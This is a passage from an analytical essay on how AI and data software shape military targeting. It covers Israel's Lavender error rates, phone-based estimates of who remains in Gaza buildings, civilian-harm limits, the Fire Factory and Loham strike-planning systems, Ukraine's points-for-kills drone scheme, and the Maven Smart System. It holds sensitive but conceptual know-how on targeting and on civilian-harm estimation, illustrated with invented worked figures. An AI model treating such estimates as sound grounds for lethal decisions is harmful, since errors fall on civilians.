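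The 10 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. They looked at whether a person had an "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. One source said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some people who had never fought as correctly flagged, and the true share of civilians among those flagged would be higher than 10 percent.

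The error rate covers only the people Lavender flagged. Dividing the same 3,700 mistakes by Gaza's population of 2.3 million would give a rate of less than 0.2 percent and make the program look far more accurate. Neither rate shows how many militants Lavender missed, because nobody sampled the people it had not flagged.

The figure of 3,700 also doesn't measure deaths. The air force did not attack everyone on the list, and when it bombed a wrongly identified man at home, it could kill his family too. B. said that most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking whether the named person belonged to Hamas might not catch that mistake, since the name could be right while someone else was carrying the phone.

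### Moving the threshold

Any scoring system of this kind flags some civilians and misses some militants, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. The figures below are invented, for a population with 30,000 militants.

| Threshold | People flagged | Civilians flagged | Militants missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 20,500 | 5% |
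| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 10% |
| Low | 37,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 27% |

The program is equally good in every row. But if staff test it at the middle threshold, find that 10 percent of flags are wrong, and then lower the threshold to get more names, that error rate no longer applies, because the program rates the added people as less likely matches.

This seems to be roughly what happened. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. He added that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began flagging police officers and civil defence staff. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that there has been no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without one, staff would have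 had little chance to notice that the error rate had changed.

### Counting people by their phones

The evacuation monitor began as a way to see whether people had obeyed the order to leave the north. Within days, officers at Israel's southern command showed journalists a map of Gaza divided into 620 sections, coloured by how much of the population had left each one. The officers said that the system tracked more than a million phones and influenced what the military could do in an area and which weapons it could use there.

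Kingsley describes how the military used the same data to estimate collateral damage. It compared phone and Wi-Fi activity in each section with its prewar level. If activity had fallen by half, it assumed that half the residents had left. Officers then typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as the section around it, so they would assume a house with ten prewar residents now held five. Seventeen soldiers and officials said that intelligence officers routinely used this method when they lacked better information.

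Estimates like these can be wrong in several ways, most of which make a place look emptier than it is. A phone without power sends no signal, and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and blocked its fuel. Damage to the phone network had the same effect. Human Rights Watch says tower signals give only an approximate position, so a phone may appear in the wrong section. It warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that few or no civilians remained.

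In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (Just Security), Alon Sapir points out the subtler problem that small children, old people and people with disabilities may not carry phones. The method measures changes in phone activity rather than counting people, so this would matter little if they left at the same rate as everyone else. But people who cannot walk far are more likely to stay behind, and when they do, phone activity falls faster than the population.

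The starting figure may have been wrong as well. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old, and more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the figures.

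An accurate population figure for a whole section can still be far off for a single house, because frightened people gather together. Before the war, sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in a three-storey building on the edge of Gaza City. By 16 November 2023 dozens of relatives had joined them, and 52 people were on the two lower floors when Israel attacked. The IDF said it was aiming at a tunnel. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

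Most of the neighbourhood had left by then. If 80 percent had gone, the method would have produced an estimate of about three people in the house. This is a reconstruction because the actual estimate is not public, but Kingsley also concludes that the formula would have produced only a handful. Tracing the phones of the building's known residents, a more careful check that could take over an hour, would not have helped either. Both methods depended on the phone network, and reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier.

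### From an empty block to an approved attack

Officers compare the occupancy estimate with the number of civilians they may put at risk. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and they sometimes risked up to five. The evidence for this change is stronger than the evidence about Lavender because The New York Times reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew about them, and the IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed.

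The phone estimate and the limit reinforce each other. If officers treat the limit as a simple cut-off, the table shows how many people, at most, could have lived in a building before the war for an attack on it to stay within the limit.

| Civilians an officer may risk | Estimate: everyone is still there | Estimate: half remain | Estimate: a fifth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
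| 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

An estimate that 80 percent of residents have left therefore has the same effect on whether an attack is allowed as raising the limit fivefold. This is reasonable if the estimate is right, because fewer people are there to be hurt. But if many more people have stayed, an officer who follows the rules will approve attacks the rules were meant to prevent, and will record the expected harm as low. The IDF says its procedures require officers to weigh military advantage against civilian harm separately for each strike. This does not guard against a wrong occupancy figure, because officers use that figure to estimate the harm.

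The military was still using this method in 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) cites two intelligence sources who noticed in May that the army was recording homes as empty or nearly empty while killing families in them. The system marked an area "green" when it estimated that no more than 20 percent of residents remained. One source said that his entire area of Khan Younis, a city in southern Gaza, was marked green although it had plainly not emptied. An air strike in Khan Younis that month killed nine of Dr. Alaa al-Najjar's ten children, and the army said afterwards that it had evacuated the area. The published account does not establish whether officers used an occupancy estimate for that house or, if they did, what it was.

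Delays before a strike made location errors worse. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A more accurate phone model would not have saved them, because the air force acted on old information without checking it again.

### Why it is hard to blame the software

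Several people who used these tools mostly blamed their orders. Before the war, the army attacked militants at home only if they were senior, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, it treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it did not know who they were. Lavender could quickly supply the names that commanders had already decided they wanted.

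Comparison with earlier wars also suggests that policy helped increase the rate of attacks. Israel attacked between 103 and 122 targets a day in Gaza in 2014, before it had the Gospel, and about 136 a day in 2021, when it first used the program. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, it attacked about 430 a day. If the software alone had caused the increase, the rate should have risen more in 2021. But the wars differed in many other ways, and the tools may have improved between 2021 and 2023.

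But looser rules might have had much less effect without the software. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value within a few weeks. In 2023 it used up much of its database of vetted targets within days, according to 11 officers and officials who spoke to The New York Times. The orders made tens of thousands of people eligible for attack, including junior militants. Without software that made it feasible to look for them all, commanders might have been unable to find most of them.

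People also decided how the tools worked together. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. One source told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Since the program worked as intended, a rule requiring a senior officer's approval would have constrained him more than a better algorithm.

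There is a serious argument that the tools reduced harm. The IDF said in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. B., who criticised much of what he had done, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Without the tools, angry people with poor information might have bombed more indiscriminately. But B. also said: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A tool can spare some people by replacing vengeful judgement and endanger others by making killing feel routine, and the testimony doesn't show which effect was larger.

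Statistical estimates can be more accurate than intelligence reports. Sapir recalls that Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month, while conventional intelligence had put it at 1,400. German records later showed that the figure was 245. He accepts that similar methods might sometimes protect civilians, provided that the military tests them against actual results. In Gaza, the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so officers had almost no way to learn whether the phone model worked.

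From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was leading to disastrously imprecise estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more often to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments, little changed for at least several weeks. Sapir argues that neglecting such checks breaches the legal duty to take feasible precautions. At least for strikes after those warnings, the military can hardly blame the software for errors that its own analysts had pointed out.

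Commanders later tightened the rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to risk more than 10 civilians in attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops, and by late January 2024 they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes. Monthly munitions use fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November to under 2,500 between February and May. +972 Magazine's sources said that American pressure, the destruction of most homes and a wish to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon all contributed. None of the sources mentioned a discovery that Lavender was inaccurate.

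### Shared data and a language model

Israel has since connected its data systems more closely. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen software unit, describes a network used in a later campaign in Iran and Lebanon that gives headquarters, pilots, ships and ground troops the same data. This should reduce some dangerous mistakes, such as a pilot attacking a place that headquarters knows is full of refugees, but it also means a wrong entry reaches everyone on the network at once.

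Unit 8200 has also built a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, from Palestinians' intercepted messages and speech, according to Noon Post's summary of a March 2025 Guardian report. The model can reportedly process Palestinian dialects and answer questions such as who spoke angrily about the army around Hebron in the past week. Noon Post predicts that it will lead to people being arrested or killed for their supposed intentions, but no strike has been publicly traced to one of the model's answers.

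Such a model would still change an analyst's work considerably. Lavender produced a number, which staff could at least in principle test against a sample, whereas a language model interprets transcripts, in which anger, jokes and family quarrels are easy to misread. An analyst who doubts an answer about a man can listen to the recordings it came from, if there is time. The analyst would find it much harder to notice a conversation the model had left out, such as one in which the man said he had nothing to do with Hamas.

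## Software that allocates munitions, aircraft and supplies

A military database can hold far more approved targets than an air force can attack in one night. Each attack needs a working aircraft, a crew, a suitable bomb, fuel for the round trip, and a route past the enemy's air defences. The target also has to be where the intelligence places it when the aircraft arrives. If any of these conditions isn't met, planners can postpone the attack, carry it out another way or leave it off the schedule, but the target remains approved.

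Different shortages rule out different targets. A shortage of fuel or tanker aircraft rules out distant targets first. A shortage of one kind of bomb affects only the targets that require it, such as deep bunkers. The order of attacks also matters, because a route may open only after an earlier wave has destroyed the radars that cover it. If a missile launcher will drive away in twenty minutes, only aircraft already nearby can reach it in time.

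In Israel's opening attacks on Iran on 13 June 2025, some 200 fighters used more than 330 weapons against more than 100 targets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). That is roughly two aircraft and three weapons for each target. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take about 2,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), so somebody has to decide which targets to attack first.

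### What Fire Factory calculates

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the IDF was using one AI system to recommend targets for airstrikes and a second, Fire Factory, to organize the resulting raids. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), Fire Factory uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, rank targets, assign thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. The IDF had used it in Gaza in 2021.

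These calculations depend on one another. A thick concrete roof requires a heavy bomb, only some aircraft can carry that bomb, and those aircraft may not be free until after midnight. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten aircraft with ten targets, before anyone considers bombs or timing. Software can compare far more of these combinations than a planner can.

Mimran and Dahan (2024), two Israeli legal scholars, describe Fire Factory in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* as merging target development and capabilities analysis, which are separate phases in the American targeting cycle. This seems inconsistent with Bloomberg's account, because a program that starts from approved targets should have no part in developing them. They may be using "target development" loosely. But ranking does blur the line between planning a raid and choosing its targets, because the targets at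 the bottom are never attacked if the list is too long to finish.

An IDF official said that human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans (The Japan Times, 2023). Mimran and Dahan likewise say that the commander makes the final decision. Approving a target means judging that it is lawful and worth attacking, while approving a plan means judging that it will work. An officer could do both conscientiously without asking why the plan includes one approved target and leaves out another.

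Officers may also have little time to question a plan. Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations* quotes an Israeli officer, Colonel Uri, as saying that work that used to take hours now takes minutes, plus a few more minutes for human review. Five minutes for a plan the size of the June 2025 opening attacks would be about three seconds per target. Nobody has reported that officers reviewed a plan of that size that quickly, and each target should have had its own earlier review. Still, a few minutes may be enough to notice that a plan sends an aircraft beyond its range, but hardly enough to work out what the plan has left out.

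There is much less public evidence about Fire Factory than about Lavender and the Gospel. The military would not comment on specific operations, and no officer has publicly described using the program under pressure, whereas six did so for Lavender. Outsiders have a list of its functions and a general assurance that people approve the results, but they can't show that it changed any particular strike.

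### How a maintenance forecast can change the targets

Even so, such a program could change which targets are attacked. Suppose commanders have approved three targets and staff have scored them by military value. Target A scores 10 and needs two sorties. Target B scores 6 and target C scores 5, and each needs one sortie.

| Sorties available | Best plan | Total value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
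| 1 | B | 6 | A and C |
| 2 | B and C | 11 | A |
| 3 | A and B | 16 | C |
| 4 | A, B and C | 21 | None |

With two sorties, the planner could attack A for 10 points, but B and C together give 11. With three sorties, A and B give 16, which beats A and C at 15. The extra sortie puts A on the list and takes C off. A small increase in sorties can thus change which targets are chosen, as well as how many. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, because it resembles filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of things.

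The extra sortie could come from predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate when a part will fail. Suppose two aircraft are ready and a third is waiting for an engine inspection. The engine is forecast to be very likely to last another twenty hours, so the planning program counts the third aircraft as available. The plan changes from B and C to A and B, although no targeting rule has changed and nobody has reconsidered the targets. If families live beside A and nobody lives near C, the forecast has put those families in danger, even though the engineers who built it may know nothing about A or C.

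The forecast is a probability, so somebody has to decide how likely an aircraft must be to fly before the program counts it. Suppose the planner counts on the third aircraft and assigns it to A, but it breaks down before take-off. If there is no time to reassign the others, only B gets attacked, for 6 points. Counting on the third aircraft therefore gives 16 points if it flies and 6 if it doesn't, while planning for two gives 11. Counting on it gives a higher average score only if it is more likely than not to fly. On some nights, the choice between a 40 percent and a 60 percent cut-off would decide whether A or C is attacked, though it may look like a maintenance decision.

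The choice of plan depends just as much on the scores. If staff had given A 12 points instead of 10, A would have been the best choice with two sorties. Such scores are rough judgements, so a lead of 11 to 10 may mean nothing. If the program shows only its best plan, the commander won't know that a quite different set of targets scored almost as well. Showing the runner-up too would be an easy way to prevent this.

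A sergeant who reports that a third aircraft is ready changes the plan in the same way, without any AI. But linked software can recalculate the plan every time a stock figure or a repair date changes, and a busy officer may see only the latest version and not notice that C has disappeared. This is an inference from how such programs work, and no strike has been publicly traced to a maintenance forecast.

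### Planning the attacks on Iran

The IDF has since described a newer planning system, Loham, in more detail. Ynet reports that the system, which the Matzpen software unit manages, links the target bank with available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces. Commanders use it to plan waves of attacks by hundreds of aircraft, and the resulting missions go to the pilots. It became operational in the June 2025 war after years of development, and the air force used it again against Iran in 2026. Loham does much of what Bloomberg said Fire Factory did, but the IDF has not said whether one replaced the other.

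The closest thing to direct evidence that this kind of software affects targeting comes from Colonel Rotem Bashi, Matzpen's commander. He told The Jerusalem Post (which spells the system's name LOCHEM) that during the 2026 war his unit's applications "helped decide priorities" and helped plan whole waves of attacks. He said they could also influence an aircraft's route so that it concentrated on some targets more than others. In the three-target example, this would mean that software helped set the scores as well as the number of sorties.

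The newspaper asked Bashi how the system had affected the order of attack for 2,600 military-industrial targets and 2,200 targets connected with the regime's hold on power. He declined to give specifics, citing operational security, so "helped decide priorities" could mean that the software ranked the targets or that it gave commanders a clearer chart to use when ranking them. Bashi also has an interest in presenting his unit's work as important. His remarks make it likely that planning software had some influence on which targets came first, but they don't show how much, or whether anyone was harmed or spared as a result.

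In a separate Ynet report, a military official said AI was helping the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon. The IDF says a human always makes the final decision to open fire, and nothing Bashi said contradicts this. American forces have a comparable tool, the Maven Smart System, which combines supply, intelligence and targeting in one program.

Militaries match some targets with munitions long before a war. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that Israeli officers came to joint planning for the Iran campaign with thousands of targets, each already paired with suitable munitions, and that the scale astonished their American counterparts. Preparing in peacetime gives analysts time to choose each weapon carefully, but that weapon may no longer be in stock when the attack takes place.

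### When the right bomb runs out

A collateral damage estimate is specific to a weapon as well as a target, so it changes if planners choose a different weapon for the same target. RUSI points out that the choice of warhead, and of a guided or unguided bomb, determines the level of destruction.

The figures in this example are invented, and real estimates rely on weapons tests and much more detailed models. Suppose an ammunition store stands among houses, and planners want at least a 90 percent chance of hitting it. A small guided bomb hits 90 percent of the time, and a small unguided bomb 30 percent. A small bomb of either kind hurts no civilians if it hits the store and two on average if it misses. A large guided bomb is as accurate as the small guided one, but wherever it lands, its blast reaches the nearest houses, where six people live.

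| Weapon | Bombs needed | Expected misses | Civilians expected to be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guided bomb | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Large guided bomb | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Small unguided bombs | 7 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

Although the unguided bombs are no more powerful than the small guided one, they do more harm because planners need seven to be reasonably sure of one hit, and about five will land elsewhere. An air force that runs out of small guided bombs therefore has to accept a much higher estimate of harm, wait for a delivery or give up the target.

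Which of these it does depends on its rules. Before October 2023, Israeli officers sometimes risked killing up to five civilians in a strike. A simple limit of five would have allowed only the small guided bomb here, so running out of it would have protected the people in the houses, at least until the next delivery. The limit of 20 that Israel adopted on 7 October would have allowed all three options. A shortage of precise weapons is thus much more dangerous for civilians when the rules are loose.

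There is some evidence that scarcity affected the choice of bombs in Gaza. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the army preferred unguided bombs for attacks on junior militants because guided bombs were expensive and in short supply. He described this as a deliberate preference and did not say that software had chosen the bombs. But a program that assigned munitions by cost and stock level, and gave junior militants a low score, would tend to make the same choice.

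Software could make substituting one weapon for another more dangerous if it failed to update the estimate of civilian harm. Suppose staff calculated the harm from a small guided bomb in peacetime and stored the figure with the target. Months later, the stock runs out and a planning program assigns a large bomb instead. If the program keeps the old figure, the commander sees an estimate of 0.2 civilians for an attack that will probably hurt six. Nobody has reported that this happened with Israel's pre-matched targets. A well-designed program would recalculate at once, as in the imagined American case of the moving target, and would probably do so more reliably than tired staff working from separate files.

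A substitute can also change how an attack unfolds. An officer in Ukrainian military intelligence told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it takes 20 to 30 drones to cover the same area as one ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a far larger explosive charge. The drones are still much cheaper. If they carry cameras and their operators stay in contact, an operator who sees a civilian can turn the drone away, which nobody can do with a ballistic missile. The cheaper substitute may therefore be less harmful, so planners need to estimate the harm from each option separately.

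### Ukraine's points for hits

The three-target example took its scores as given. Real staffs usually derive scores from the commander's priorities and keep them secret. Ukraine, however, published many of the scores it gives to Russian targets and has changed them several times, so we can ask whether soldiers' choices changed too.

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also known as ePoints, began on a small scale in August 2024. A unit films a successful strike and sends the video to Kyiv, where analysts verify it and award points. The unit can spend the points on drones, jamming equipment and ground robots in an online shop called Brave1 Market, and the defence ministry pays for them. DT Next's *Gamifying the war*, a New York Times article from autumn 2025, gives most of the values below.

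| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Killing a soldier | 12 (originally 2, then 6) |
| Wounding a soldier | 8 |
| Killing a drone pilot | 25 |
| Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Damaging a tank | 20 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | Up to 70 |

Sources disagree on when the reward for killing a soldier rose from 6 points to 12. The Lowdown Blog (2026), reposting a Telegraph article, says May 2025. But BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* still gave 6 as the current value that July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026) puts the doubling in the autumn. The values are now classified. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports that the defence ministry announced in 2026 that killing a drone operator would earn double the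 points for an ordinary infantryman. The published values, 25 for an operator and 12 for an infantryman, already had almost that ratio.

The increases greatly reduced a tank's value relative to a soldier's. Destroying a tank earned as much as killing 20 soldiers when each soldier was worth 2 points, but only as much as killing three or four when each was worth 12. Suppose a crew has one drone left and can attack either a soldier it is sure to kill or a tank it may fail to destroy. The tank earns more points on average if the chance of destroying it is above 5 percent at 2 points per soldier, or above 30 percent at 12 points.

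In the summer of 2025, a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera cost 4.5, and a Vampire, a heavy drone that carries up to 33 pounds of explosives, cost 43. At those prices, killing one soldier earned enough points for one basic drone under the original values and for nine once the reward reached 12 points. A brigade called the Birds of the Magyar earned more than 25,000 points in May 2025 and exchanged them for 600 Vampires.

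### Did the points change what soldiers attacked?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise Ukraine's points scheme for drone attacks and is now defence minister, said that raising the reward for killing infantry from 2 to 6 points doubled the number of kills in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*. He also said that drone deliveries could not keep up. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* reports that Russian casualties in September 2025 were twice those of the previous October, partly because of the scheme.

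These figures are weak evidence that the points changed what drone crews targeted, because Russian tactics were changing at the same time. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that the shift towards infantry "was dictated by the battlefield itself". Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of men forward on foot, so crews would have killed more soldiers and destroyed fewer tanks even if the points had stayed the same. Officials may have raised the reward for killing soldiers because soldiers had already become the most common target.

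Soldiers disagree about whether the system changes which targets they attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who analyses lessons learned for a drone regiment, told Business Insider that it was "absolutely" leading soldiers to go after different types of targets, in an article reposted by Low (2026). He thought they were passing over the closest targets for ones the general staff considered important. But a drone commander with the call sign Stun told The New York Times that his team went where it was needed and did not chase points. DroneXL (2026) describes a brigade near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, that prefers to attack supplies and equipment because, as one member put it, someone who fights only infantry is "hitting what Russia doesn't value".

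Behaviour that the scheme's designers did not want is stronger evidence that the incentive affected units. A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Changes in Russian tactics can't explain the disputes over credit. The attacks on disabled vehicles are less clear-cut evidence, since Russian crews can sometimes recover and repair a disabled tank. Soldiers told The New York Times that some infantry units also set up drone teams to earn points and equipment. The incentive therefore seems to have affected what units did, but nobody outside the Ukrainian government can say by how much.

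The government could probably find out by comparing what units attacked in the same sector in the weeks before and after a change in values, when Russian tactics had had little time to shift. It has verified videos of strikes from before and after each change, with the unit and the time. Comparing units inside and outside the scheme would be harder because, according to Fedorov, 90 to 95 percent of fighting units were already taking part in July 2025.

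### A human-run scheme with a feedback loop

The points scheme uses very little AI. Officials set the values, analysts watch the videos and award the points, and units decide what to buy. Contracts, invoices and delivery records are digital, according to UNITED24 Media, but that is ordinary office software. Some tools in DELTA, the military's battlefield data system, use AI to recognise objects, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, but there is no indication that they decide who gets points. The scheme does reward units for using drones with AI assistance, and the verified videos help train AI models, as *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports.

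Ukraine's experience is therefore evidence about supply incentives rather than AI, but it shows that a supply system can influence targeting without issuing orders. A program that distributed drones according to past results would create much the same incentive, even if its designers saw it only as a way to cut waste.

Such a system also reinforces itself. Fedorov told The Guardian, in remarks carried by The Independent, that units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill more infantry. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that units earned 914,101 points in one month, of which a single special operations centre earned 101,074, or about 11 percent. Giving that centre more drones may be an excellent use of them if it is unusually skilled. But a unit in a quiet sector, or one whose work is hard to film, will earn less even if its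 work is just as important.

Ukraine has limited this effect in two ways. The points buy equipment on top of the standard state supply (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*, 2026), so a unit that earns none still receives drones. The government has also extended the rewards to other work, including reconnaissance and supply delivery by ground robots. The updated system also covers snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Updated e-Points system*). The extra supply is still large. Units have ordered more than 500,000 drones with points (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*).

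Shortages continue to limit what Ukraine can attack. In 2026, its drone forces were attacking rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure in Crimea. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, said that year that they had 14 percent of what they would need to carry out the campaign at full capacity, PBS News reports. With so little equipment, how commanders rank those targets probably matters more than whether any particular one is on the approved list.

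The scheme can also encourage restraint. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing him, because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. A crew seeking points therefore has a reason to let a soldier surrender. Officials could in principle also award points for calling off an attack when civilians appear, although it would be difficult to verify that a crew had done so.

### Fewer wasted sorties, or more attacks

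Better planning software can prevent some harm. In the IDF, a program called Gantt-IT tracks timing across the forces and is meant to stop two units from attacking the same objective, or an aircraft from bombing a place that Israeli troops have just entered. Officers used to coordinate this by phone. A duplicated attack exposes everyone nearby to a second explosion for no military gain. Fire Weaver, a system from the Israeli company Rafael, chooses which weapon should attack a target based on location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition. Mimran and Dahan say that its aims include reducing collateral damage and friendly fire.

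Forecasting demand could help even more. In the bomb example, having one small guided bomb at the right airbase reduced the expected harm from almost ten civilians to less than one. A supply officer who sends it there a week early may protect more people than a lawyer who reviews the attack on the night, because the lawyer can only approve or reject the available weapons. This seems to be the best humanitarian argument for AI in logistics, and it doesn't require the software to make any judgement about people.

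However, commanders can use the sorties that software saves to attack more targets. Suppose an air force has four sorties and software prevents it from wasting one on a building that another unit has already destroyed. In the three-target example, the fourth useful sortie allows the air force to attack C as well as A and B. That is a military gain and may shorten the war, but it endangers the people near C. Published accounts of Fire Factory and Loham give no figures for wasted sorties, civilian harm or the number of attacks with and without the software, so they can't show which effect has been larger.

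Commanders could also use some of the time they save to check the plan. If a raid that once took four hours to plan now takes ten minutes, officers could spend an extra hour looking for civilians and comparing the plan with the runner-up, and still launch nearly three hours sooner.

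## The Maven Smart System: supply, intelligence and targeting in one program

The American military increasingly does this planning, and much of its intelligence work, in one program, Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system grew out of the project that sent drone-video software to Somalia in 2017, but video is now only one of its inputs. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a version that drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

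Maven puts data from many sources, including drone footage, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents, on a single map that all its users share. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around anything in live footage that might be a target. A user can select the box, see which aircraft or launchers could attack it, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Maven also passes the work from the analyst to the officer who chooses the target, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

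Maven later gained language models. Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS describes three tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can consult an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. These tools ran on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it. The choice matters because a test of how well one model summarises reports is weak evidence of how well its successor will.

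### Who uses it, and what it replaced

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Every American regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). NATO has its own version, which is cleared for its classified network and accepts models from several companies, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*.

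Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that before Maven, staff worked across eight or nine separate systems and were "literally moving detections left and right". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that he later put the number at "six, eight, ten". Some analysts carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. The Marines have replaced their manual situation reports, in which units describe their own condition and activity, with an application inside Maven.

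Supply is the least finished part of the Maven Smart System. According to Harper, Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon was "not good at" connecting its supply chains to the rest of its data.

### One launcher, three staffs

Several staffs can use the same piece of data, such as the position of a rocket launcher. In a recent exercise, according to the U.S. Department of War, soldiers and airmen practised loading a truck-mounted launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it while it received targeting data through Maven. A launcher moved this way can be far from its recorded position within hours.

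Suppose Maven shows a launcher 60 kilometres from an enemy radar, and the launcher's rockets can reach 70 kilometres. If the crew drove 20 kilometres further from the radar that morning and nobody updated the record, the radar is out of range, even though Maven shows the launcher close enough to hit it.

| Staff | Why they need the location | What the old position causes |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | To send rockets to the right place by a safe road | A convoy drives to an empty crossroads |
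| Intelligence | To tell the army's own vehicles from the enemy's | A large military vehicle appears where no friendly unit should be |
| Targeting | To find a launcher that can reach the radar | The program offers a launcher that is now 80 kilometres away and out of range |

The convoy driver will probably discover the mistake first. If he reports it and someone corrects the shared record, all three staffs see the new position at once. With separate records, the supply officers might correct theirs while an intelligence analyst was still trying to identify the vehicle.

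A site visit is much less likely to correct a wrong label on an enemy building. Supply, intelligence and targeting staff may all rely on the label, but none of them will drive to the building before an attack.

### When everyone reads the same record

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how keeping separate records can lead to mistaken attacks. American air planners have been compiling target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, and different commands often have to edit their own copies. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a command with an old copy may still attack it. A shared list would prevent this by showing every command the change as soon as one person made it.

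The disadvantage, as with the warehouse's database entry, is that the staffs no longer check the information independently. Suppose three staffs research a building separately, and each has a 10 percent chance of misidentifying the building's purpose. There is a 27 percent chance that at least one is wrong, but only a 0.1 percent chance that all three are. A mistake therefore usually shows up as a disagreement, which takes time to resolve but gives somebody a reason to investigate. Now suppose they share one record with only a 5 percent chance of being wrong. There are fewer mistakes overall, but all three staffs are wrong together fifty times as often, with no disagreement to alert them.

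The old arrangement gave less protection than this suggests, because many of the spreadsheets were copies of one another. A large number of data sources can mislead in the same way. If an old intelligence report appears in three of Maven's feeds, an analyst may think three sources agree when there is only one.

A shared record may also encourage automation bias. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may come to believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Software can check whether two records match, but it can't detect that both are out of date without newer information.

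### Twenty people instead of two thousand

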